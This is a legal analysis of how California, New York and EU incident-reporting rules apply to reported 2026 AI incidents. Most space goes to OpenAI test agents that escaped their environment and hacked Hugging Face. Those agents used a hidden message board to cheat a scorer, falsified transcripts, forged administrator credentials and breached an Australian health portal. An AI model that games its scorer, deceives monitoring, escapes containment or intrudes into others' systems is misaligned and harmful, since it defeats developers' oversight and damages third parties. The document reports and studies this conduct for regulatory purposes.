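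In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

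Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit, to report serious incidents. They report first to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, not to the AI Office. A frontier developer has this duty only if it provides such a system itself, for instance by selling a recruitment tool built on its own model. The Code's deadlines of two, ten and 15 days match those in Article 73. Its five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart there, which is another sign that the Code added this category to the Act's list.

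The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 7 November 2025. At the end of May 2026, the European Commission's consultation page still had only the draft, in which several lists of examples end in a bracketed ellipsis as a placeholder for further examples.

According to the National Law Review, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an unofficial online copy, still gives 2 August 2026 as that article's effective date. Even if Article 73 formally applies, its duty on providers of high-risk systems has little practical effect while the rules for those systems are on hold. The delay does not affect Article 55, so for now companies with the most capable models must report serious incidents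 under EU law, while companies that sell hiring software in practice do not have to.

### A model that never leaves the company

Many of the incidents officials would most like to hear about may involve models that only the developer can use. The legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and calls it an open question whether the Act covers such internal use.

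The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A model reaches the market when someone first supplies it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Pistillo argues that this phrase can include a company supplying its own staff, since a 2023 EU regulation on deforestation defines it to include use in the trader's own business. But the Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing or development before release. Pistillo reconciles these provisions by reading the Act as able to cover internal use unless that use is solely for scientific research, and as arguably not covering testing before internal use. On that reading, a new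 model's escape during its first safety test would be among the hardest incidents to cover.

The European Commission regards a model as on the market if the provider uses it in internal processes that are essential for offering a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that checks a public chatbot's conversations for abuse should qualify. One that only helps researchers write experimental code may not, though a company that builds its next product that way would find it hard to keep arguing that the work is inessential.

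Another argument may bring more models under the reporting rules. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run, and that any further development by the same provider is part of the same model. Signatories of the Code commit to reporting serious incidents throughout this lifecycle. If a company retrains a released model and the new version injures someone during internal testing, the company can't easily claim that the version is unreleased, because the Commission treats it as part of a model already on the market. This still leaves a gap for models from a new training run that the company has not released and may never release. According to TNW, OpenAI described the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an internal research model that was never released.

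### The four cases under European rules

The table applies the European rules to the four invented cases, assuming the model is on the EU market and its provider has signed the Code. The results under New York's law are the same as under California's.

| Case | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights and nobody has yet been harmed | No | Yes |
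| A criminal uses the model to black out a regional grid for two days, causing $200 million in losses and no injuries | No | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A user dies after following the model's advice to double a medicine's dose | No | Yes, if the provider suspects a link with reasonable likelihood |
| The model hides some of its actions from the developer's monitoring and no harm follows | Only if the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No, unless it got at its own weights |

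A provider that had not signed the Code could contest the stolen weights, for the reasons above. It could not contest the death in the same way, because the Act says "a person" and bad medical advice is a foreseeable result of letting the public ask a chatbot about medicine. A provider's best reply would be that the Code asks for its commitments to be read in light of systemic risk, and that one wrong answer to one patient is not systemic. I doubt a court would accept this against such plain words, but it might help a company argue that it need not report a death whose link to the chatbot is doubtful. A service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who die soon after using it, so the number of deaths it must report depends heavily on what "reasonable likelihood" means in practice. Neither Article 3(49) nor Article 55 specifies whether the death has to occur in Europe.

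The blackout is harder to classify. A power grid is critical infrastructure, but the supply returned after two days, so the disruption was not irreversible unless the attacker wrecked equipment that will take years to replace. The property category may apply if the outage ruined machinery or goods, though lost sales alone probably don't count. Under the remaining category, cybersecurity, the model's role in helping someone break into the grid's control systems fits the Code's wording well but the Commission's guidelines less well. If a hospital patient had died because a generator failed, the blackout would clearly count as a serious incident, because an indirect contribution to a death is enough.

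The comparison reverses for the deceptive model. The Code's definition of deception includes evading oversight, but the Code treats this behaviour as something for providers to assess, not as an incident with a reporting deadline. The AI Office might read about the episode later in a company's safety documentation. If the model secretly tried to copy out its weights and failed, there is a strong case that the attempt must be reported in California, but in Europe it looks like a near miss. The exception is if the model opened the weight files, because the Code's glossary counts unauthorised access as exfiltration.

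## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested against the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. Cal OES, the office that receives California's incident reports, later said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That conclusion is hard to dispute for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, but it is open to real doubt for the fourth, deception of the developer.

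### From the first signs to the outside reports

In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the attack back to May. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a task that depended on files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. Within a week other agents were leaving notes for one another on that server, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

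In late June, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server went down on 4 July. Responders then found the break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It says the message board's significance was not yet apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

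The agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Their test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems, using flaws in Hugging Face's software and login credentials that users had exposed online. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

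Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network prompted a new investigation, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

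Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's own is 37 pages long, and an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the risks of AI, is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis covers much less time than OpenAI's account. Mission Local says that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Virtually all the data came from 7 to 13 July, according to Redwood's summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

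The investigators also agreed not to examine several questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended and how good the company's own investigation was. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of May and June relies on the company's own statements. Their evidence on the attack itself is much better. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

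### Who told the officials

Public information on this point is limited. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED gives no names or dates. In its technical report's chapter on the initial response, OpenAI lists its dealings with Hugging Face, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the maker of the package server, but mentions no government office.

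On 10 August, two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), John Lindsay of OpenAI says that the company had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that knowledge of the summer's incidents came from "voluntary public disclosure" rather than from a reporting obligation. He said his staff had since briefed frontier developers on what SB 53 requires and were working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information.

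If Snow's account is complete, the state learned about the attack from public announcements. OpenAI made its first announcement eight days after the attack ended.

### The finding of 10 August

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the state's new portal. Snow did not give a number. He said his office was working with the companies and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

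Snow did not say which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan then listed some: the computing and spending thresholds, 50 people killed or injured, or a billion dollars in damage. Earlier in the hearing she had said that a loss of control must threaten harm on that scale to count, although the statute requires only one death or bodily injury. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, summarized reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither the paper nor her exchange with Snow mentions deception, the only category that does not require anyone to have been harmed.

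OpenAI's witness, Lindsay, was more cautious than the state. He said "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings, and that he could not give a categorical legal classification until the company had finished investigating. Cal OES had apparently reached its conclusion while OpenAI, which had all the evidence, said it had not yet reached one.

When Snow testified, OpenAI had already described the secret message board at a security conference on 5 August, but METR and Redwood did not publish their findings about falsified transcripts until 16 days later. Cal OES may have known more in private, but its public reasoning did not become fuller afterwards. In an article written after the August reports, Mission Local quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a good reason to exclude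 a criminal's break-in to OpenAI's payroll, but it has little bearing on an attack that the company's own models carried out.

Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She may be right in this case, since few statutory reports would run to 37 pages. But OpenAI chose when to publish and what outsiders could examine.

### Weights, mass harm and loss of control

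Nothing in OpenAI's or the investigators' accounts suggests that the agents copied a frontier model's weights. The agents took code, credentials and parts of some datasets. On 19 July, other agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Such access might be a first step toward stealing weights, but OpenAI's description of that episode doesn't mention a theft. The weights category also requires a death or an injury, and none of the accounts describes either.

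The conduct matches the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Snow said that no human had directed the intrusions. But the attack lacks the required scale. Copying code and data does not obviously destroy property, and the cost of investigating and rebuilding would have to be enormous to reach $1 billion.

On the looser reading of the law, any harm from an incident of the dangerous type would be enough. Even then, someone would have to show that the attack carried a foreseeable risk of mass harm. They could argue that many developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so an intruder with administrator control could in principle tamper with files that thousands of companies then run. But the agents were looking for test answers, so Cal OES could reasonably conclude that this danger was too remote.

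Most people would call the attack a loss of control. Bauer-Kahan used the phrase at the hearing, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, used it when speaking to Mission Local. Lindsay suggested that one relevant factor is whether a model is still directed towards the objective it was given. OpenAI could use that factor to argue that its agents never went out of control, because they were pursuing a high score throughout. But Lindsay also mentioned whether humans could contain the model, and the argument fails on that factor because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Neither factor affects the legal answer, since nobody was hurt.

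Hugging Face's losses could have been enough to meet the definition in California's July 2025 draft, which counted a loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception category applies only to frontier models. The main model in the attack was an internal research prototype. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that also took part, so both are very probably frontier models.

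The investigators found that agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false output of this kind. The agents were trying to keep the scorer from seeing evidence of cheating and failing them. They also altered some activity logs to try to rewrite the transcripts, but the transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators saw no successful change to the real record. All the false outputs the investigators saw were tests that were easy to spot. Greenblatt adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description.

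OpenAI could argue that this was cheating on a test, since the target was a scoring program, which is neither a safety control nor a monitoring system, and the deception was mostly crude. But transcripts are one of the main records a developer has of what its agents did, and an agent that falsifies its transcript to fool the scorer also leaves a false record for every engineer who reads it later. The statute requires only that a model use deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, whether or not the deception succeeds or targets a human.

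Other acts in OpenAI's report may fit the statute's wording better. In late June, and again on 19 July, agents used forged administrator credentials to gain control of OpenAI's package server. Most people would consider this deceptive, like showing a guard a forged pass, and the server's access rules were plainly among the developer's controls. One objection is that security engineers would call this exploiting a flaw, and that counting every forged credential as deception would bring in a large share of all hacking by models against their own developers. The legislature did not define "deceptive techniques", so either reading is possible.

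**The exclusion for evaluations.** SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its deception category, and only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's statement that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running" is therefore too broad, as is Mission Local's description of SB 53 as covering incidents that happen "outside of an evaluation". If the agents had injured someone during the same test, the exclusion would not have excused OpenAI from reporting a loss of control.

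ExploitGym was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. It prompts models to hack, but the controls they were supposed to break belonged to the practice targets. OpenAI could argue that telling a model to break through security controls in a sense invites it to subvert OpenAI's too. But OpenAI's own report states that the agents' actions were unintended and that they "were not trying to do the task as OpenAI had intended", so the company could hardly also claim that it designed the test to produce that behaviour.

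An earlier episode shows what the exclusion does cover. According to KQED, a researcher in April asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed test system and contact the researcher, and it succeeded. If the model had deceived Anthropic's monitoring while escaping, the company could fairly have called that an elicited result. Mythos also went beyond its task and built a way to reach the wider internet, and the company would have a weaker case for calling any deception in that step elicited.

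**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This condition is the hardest to settle. In favour of reporting, the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the statute's list of catastrophic conduct. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of an automated group of agents "acting offensively without authorization", and says that the capabilities shown represent a critical shift in the security landscape. Those statements would be hard to reconcile with telling Cal OES that the risk had not materially increased.

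The first of two arguments against is that OpenAI's normal safeguards were off. After the incident, the company measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also says that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but SB 53 counts risks from developing and using a model inside the company, where those safeguards were missing, as well as from releasing it.

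The other part concerns the wording, and I find it stronger. The model must deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, which on a strict reading means that the deception itself has to reveal the danger. The false transcripts were clumsy and fooled nobody for long, while the hacking, which was the frightening part of the episode, mostly involved no deception of OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that the agents' deceptive and dangerous acts were separate, and that the statute requires a single act to be both.

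The forged credentials come closest to meeting that objection. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used them to regain administrator access to the package server. In the same run, the agents gained full control of a cluster of machines and obtained access tokens for the service where OpenAI keeps its secrets. The same act was both the deception and the loss of the developer's control. If any event that summer was a critical safety incident under SB 53, it was probably this one. It took place in OpenAI's own network, nearly a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

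A developer could easily have fitted these events to the statute, but there were also respectable arguments against reporting them. On 28 July OpenAI said that, once its review was complete, it would take the matter to its safety committees under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own risk thresholds. The committees' findings would be good evidence on the last condition. Snow's answer 13 days later did not refer to this step.

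### New York and Europe

The amended RAISE Act was not in force, and it would have changed little. Its definition is the same as California's, so the argument over deception would have been the same. Its "reasonable belief" standard would have made it harder for OpenAI to wait for a final investigation, but the Act has no instruction to read it liberally, which would have helped the company. GPT-5.6 Sol has the necessary connection with New York through its users there, but the prototype might not, because OpenAI never released it.

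New York's first version would have fitted the attack much better. It covered a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, as these agents did, and it did not require deception. OpenAI could still have disputed whether there was demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm.

The case for requiring a report is strongest under the European rules. By signing the Code of Practice, OpenAI agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. This intrusion was surely serious, since it gave agents administrator-level access to part of another company's production systems. But the prototype never went on the market, and the AI Act may not apply to a model that a company only tests.

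GPT-5.6 Sol largely removes that difficulty. The investigators estimate that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and OpenAI's report confirms that it took an active part. One GPT-5.6 agent took rows from a private dataset and put them in a public one. If those rows contained personal data, the Act's fundamental rights category, read literally, might also apply. OpenAI could object that the test version had weaker safeguards than the one it sells, but the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, and changing safeguards is a smaller step than retraining.

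The Commission's statements about the German website and the RubyGems incident do not show whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office.

### The other intrusions of 2026

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models got into the systems of real organisations. The models had not escaped from anything, since an outside firm that ran the tests had left the internet connection open. Claude's instructions said that it had no connection, and the organisations' names were very similar to those of the fictional targets. Anthropic published the cases on 30 July.

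These incidents are further from SB 53's definition than the attack on Hugging Face. Guru reported no injury and described no attempt to mislead Anthropic. She said that one of the models was not a frontier model, so the law would not have covered it even if it had done far more damage. She suggested that lawmakers consider whether the computing threshold is too high. In Europe the cases could count as cyberattacks, though Guru said that the models used very basic techniques and that no customer data was affected, which would help Anthropic argue that the breaches were not "serious".

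Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Snow said that systems from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had got into the production systems of real businesses, and that the companies had disclosed all of these incidents voluntarily. KQED's July article on the attack listed Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI among the developers that had disclosed no such incidents, and noted that this did not mean none had happened. The day before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, it said that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

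The German website case differs slightly because the agents were using someone else's site to talk to each other. Mission Local says SB 53 did not cover it, which is right for the three categories that require harm. Whether the deception category applies depends on why the agents moved their conversation there. They may have been avoiding their developer's monitoring, or they may have found a convenient place to write. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without the transcripts, and the company has to decide for itself whether it has something to report.

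### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The text of the vetoed bill supports him. It would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Qualifying incidents included a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls, both of which happened in July.

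OpenAI could still have contested the increase in risk, much as it could under SB 53. But the state would not also have needed to find a deception, so OpenAI would have had one fewer argument. Calvin claims more broadly that SB 1047 would have allowed the state to start on mandatory audits and on obligations to prevent incidents like this one. It is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed the message board in May. An internal team at OpenAI did notice it, and the tests continued.

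Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in having been right. He also told KQED that he still thinks SB 53, the compromise, is a strong law. Newsom's office responded that the governor had signed SB 53 and that the law is designed to allow updates as threats change. By late August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was asking for such an update.

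## How long a developer has to report, and when the clock starts

California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give it 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. All these periods start when the company learns of the incident, not when it happens, so a developer that takes two months to work out what its model did can still report on time.

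| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident | Amended report, optional |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | Amended report, optional |
| Both state laws, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses this risk | None specified |
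| Code of Practice, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same | The same |
| Code of Practice, death | 10 days | The same | The same |
| Code of Practice, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | The same | The same |
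| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | Not specified |

The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which gives the text as it will appear in the state's General Business Law.

The 24-hour rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred. If thieves copy a model's weights and threaten to use them to make a nerve agent within days, the 24-hour deadline does not apply, though the company would presumably call the police anyway. The rule fits better when an AI agent has injured a factory worker and still controls the machinery.

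A 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports. Both laws make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour one but don't say whether a company that has alerted the police must still file the ordinary report, so a careful company would file it anyway.

The Code gives a signatory ten days to report a death but only five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so its deadlines do not always get shorter as the harm gets worse. A likely reason is that an intruder may still be in the network, whereas the harm from a fatal incident is usually over by the time anyone reports it. That reasoning is weaker when a chatbot is still giving other users the same fatal advice. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 73, the separate rule for high-risk systems, allows two days to report "widespread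 infringements", but the Code allows 15 days for any breach of fundamental rights obligations, however many people it affects.

All four of the Code's deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the European Commission does not define in the chapter. A company could plausibly claim the exception during a fast-moving attack, when officials would most want its report.

The Code's commitment on incidents (European Commission, 2025) starts with the Act's phrase "without undue delay", so the numbered deadlines are probably outer limits. A signatory that knows everything on the first day but waits until the fifth to report has arguably delayed unduly.

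Signatories must send an update every four weeks until an incident is "resolved", meaning the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company makes that judgement first, so it has some control over when the 60 days for its final report begin. It gains little by delaying, though, because it must keep sending updates in the meantime.

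### What the company has to learn

A hypothetical case shows how the triggers differ. Suppose that on 2 March a developer's engineers notice unexplained traffic leaving a test network and open a ticket. On 10 March a chemical plant announces that someone remotely tampered with its valves and a worker was seriously burned. On 24 March an engineer matches the traffic to the plant and finds that one of the developer's AI agents sent the commands. On 14 April the developer's lawyers conclude that the incident was a loss of control.

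The reporting clock does not start on 2 March under any of the three regimes, because unexplained traffic is not an incident. If the engineers had closed the ticket as a glitch, the clock might never have started.

**California.** The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", but SB 53 does not define discovery. The company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its lawyers decided that the event qualified as one, which would make the deadline 29 April. An official could answer that the company discovered the incident on 24 March, when it knew what had happened, even if it had not yet worked out the legal label, which would make the deadline 8 April. The statute doesn't settle the point, but I think the official has the better argument, because otherwise a company could extend its own deadline by asking its lawyers to take their time.

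SB 53 also has no provision for what a company ought to have known. By contrast, the US rule on medical record breaches treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under such a rule, an official could argue that the developer should have compared its strange traffic with the news soon after 10 March.

**New York.** The 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. In the invented case, the company had such facts on 24 March, so its report would be due on 27 March, even though nobody there had yet concluded that an incident had occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their internal procedures can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet this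 deadline.

The RAISE Act joins its two triggers with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one governs. A developer that learned the facts in March and made its determination in April could therefore claim to be on time if it reported within 72 hours of the determination. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the reasonable belief trigger almost pointless. The DFS office could also settle the question by rule.

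Under the Code of Practice, the clock starts when a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident. Knowing about the accident at the plant on 10 March would not start it. The company learned of its agent's role on 24 March, so it would have until 29 March to report if the tampering counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and until 8 April if only the worker's burns count.

A signatory must report harms that it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" its model caused, but the deadline runs from when it is "aware" of the model's involvement. A company that strongly suspected involvement on 12 March could therefore say that it was not yet aware of it. The sensible reading is that a reasonable suspicion starts the clock, since a duty to report suspicions would mean little if the deadline waited for proof. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Article 73 deadlines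 for high-risk systems work this way, beginning when a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood of a causal link to its system.

If the engineer had needed until June to match the traffic to the plant, all the deadlines would have moved to June too. New York's wording penalises a developer for being slow to act on facts it has, but not for being slow to look for them. California's wording may not penalise either delay.

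Other duties fill part of this gap. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks that describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they must follow those frameworks, so a large company that ignored its alarms could be in breach of its own framework. Signatories of the Code agree to give incident tracking adequate resources. They also acknowledge that evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone recognises an incident, and that they need to start keeping records before then. Officials could cite these duties after a late report, but none of them sets a reporting deadline.

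### The July attack counted in days

If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had been reportable under all three regimes, and New York's law had already been in force, the date of discovery could have been any of at least four days. The table shows the deadlines counted from each day. The 24-hour deadline would apply only if the events had put someone's life or health at imminent risk.

| What OpenAI knew | 24 hours | 72 hours (New York) | 5 days (Code) | 15 days (California) |
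|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: a team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet | 27 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: responders trace an alert to agents in a hacking test | 28 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find that the package server has been taken over | 6 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the breach at Hugging Face | 21 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

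The last date, 20 July, is the easiest to defend. OpenAI writes that on that day it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and OpenAI concluded that the two events were probably connected. That conclusion would meet New York's reasonable belief standard and the Code's reasonable likelihood standard on the same day. OpenAI could hardly have known enough on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer.

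The Code's deadline of 25 July fell on a Saturday. Under a general EU rule, a time limit that ends on a weekend extends to the next working day, so OpenAI might have had until Monday 27 July, if that rule applies to a voluntary code. It would then have had to send an update by 22 or 24 August, and another every four weeks until the incident was resolved. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of the ordinary deadlines, so deadlines counted from this starting point would not have brought the first news any sooner.

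If the agents' takeover of the package server with forged credentials was itself a critical safety incident, OpenAI had the main facts on 5 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would then have fallen on 8 July, three days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after they had finished.

OpenAI reported the flaw in the package server to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July, only a day after OpenAI's responders found the damage. Telling a supplier about a flaw is routine for a security team, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought of the same events as an AI incident.

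Dating discovery to 27 June gives a similar result. The 15 days would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

May is harder to defend as the starting point. The attack took place in July, so nobody could have discovered it in May. An official would have to argue either that the events of May were themselves a reportable incident or that everything from May to July was one continuing incident. The first argument is difficult because agents leaving each other notes with credentials that OpenAI had given them is not obviously deception, and it injured nobody. The second argument has some support. According to OpenAI, the agents that built a new message board on 8 July had trained while the old one was available, so they may have learned the habit then. But they got out through a different flaw, and some of the May activity that involved Hugging Face came from an unrelated research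 project. I don't think a court would date discovery to May.

Another dispute would be over whose knowledge counts, since staff saw the message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incident response understood its significance. Neither state law specifies whether a company "discovers" an incident when an engineer sees it or when a manager understands it. California's Civil Code generally treats a company as having notice of what its employees and others who act for it know and ought to pass on, so a company could not safely rely on poor internal communication to excuse a late report. But a team that saw something odd without understanding it may have had nothing to pass on.

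OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". None of the three regimes sets a deadline for reporting early signals.

### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

Another case from 2026 involved a longer delay, part of which passed before OpenAI noticed the incident and part before it told anyone. In June an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was doing research on medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency,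 then got into the Medicare portal between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is the date some reports give.

OpenAI did not notice the break-in at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI therefore learned of the incident no later than that date. It told Services Australia by email on 10 September, another 29 days later.

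The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox, and began trying to confirm the flaw the following Monday. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He also said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had not detected the breach.

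Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. He added that OpenAI had learned it is better to inform people even with partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

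Reporting deadlines are meant to prevent delays for the reason Kwon originally gave. Counted from 12 August, the deadline would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August under the Code's five-day limit and 27 August under California's 15-day limit. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the California date. All three regimes let a company report before it has all the facts. The two states allow an amended report later, and signatories of the Code record in their reports what they do not yet know.

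Under the definitions, however, these deadlines probably would not have applied to OpenAI. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. There is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. Under the Code, the answer would depend on whether the breach was "serious", and Kwon told the inquiry that it was "not super-sophisticated". The model was also internal, so the AI Act might not apply to it.

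Even a well-drafted definition would not have affected the first 54 days. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written to the agency, so the victim could not be relied on to report it. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Any incident it finds in the oldest records will be most of a year old before the reporting clock starts.

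### Nuclear plants, networks and personal data

Operators of American nuclear plants have far less time than AI developers. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's event notification rule, an operator that declares an emergency must call the Commission within one hour. It has four hours for events such as an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor, and eight hours for others, including conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working. The four- and eight-hour periods start when the event occurs, not when the operator discovers it. Operators must also submit a written report on the more significant events within 60 days of discovering them. These periods may change, because the nuclear industry's trade body asked the Commission in 2018 to drop the calls for non-emergencies, and a May 2025 executive order requires the Commission to overhaul its regulations within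 18 months.

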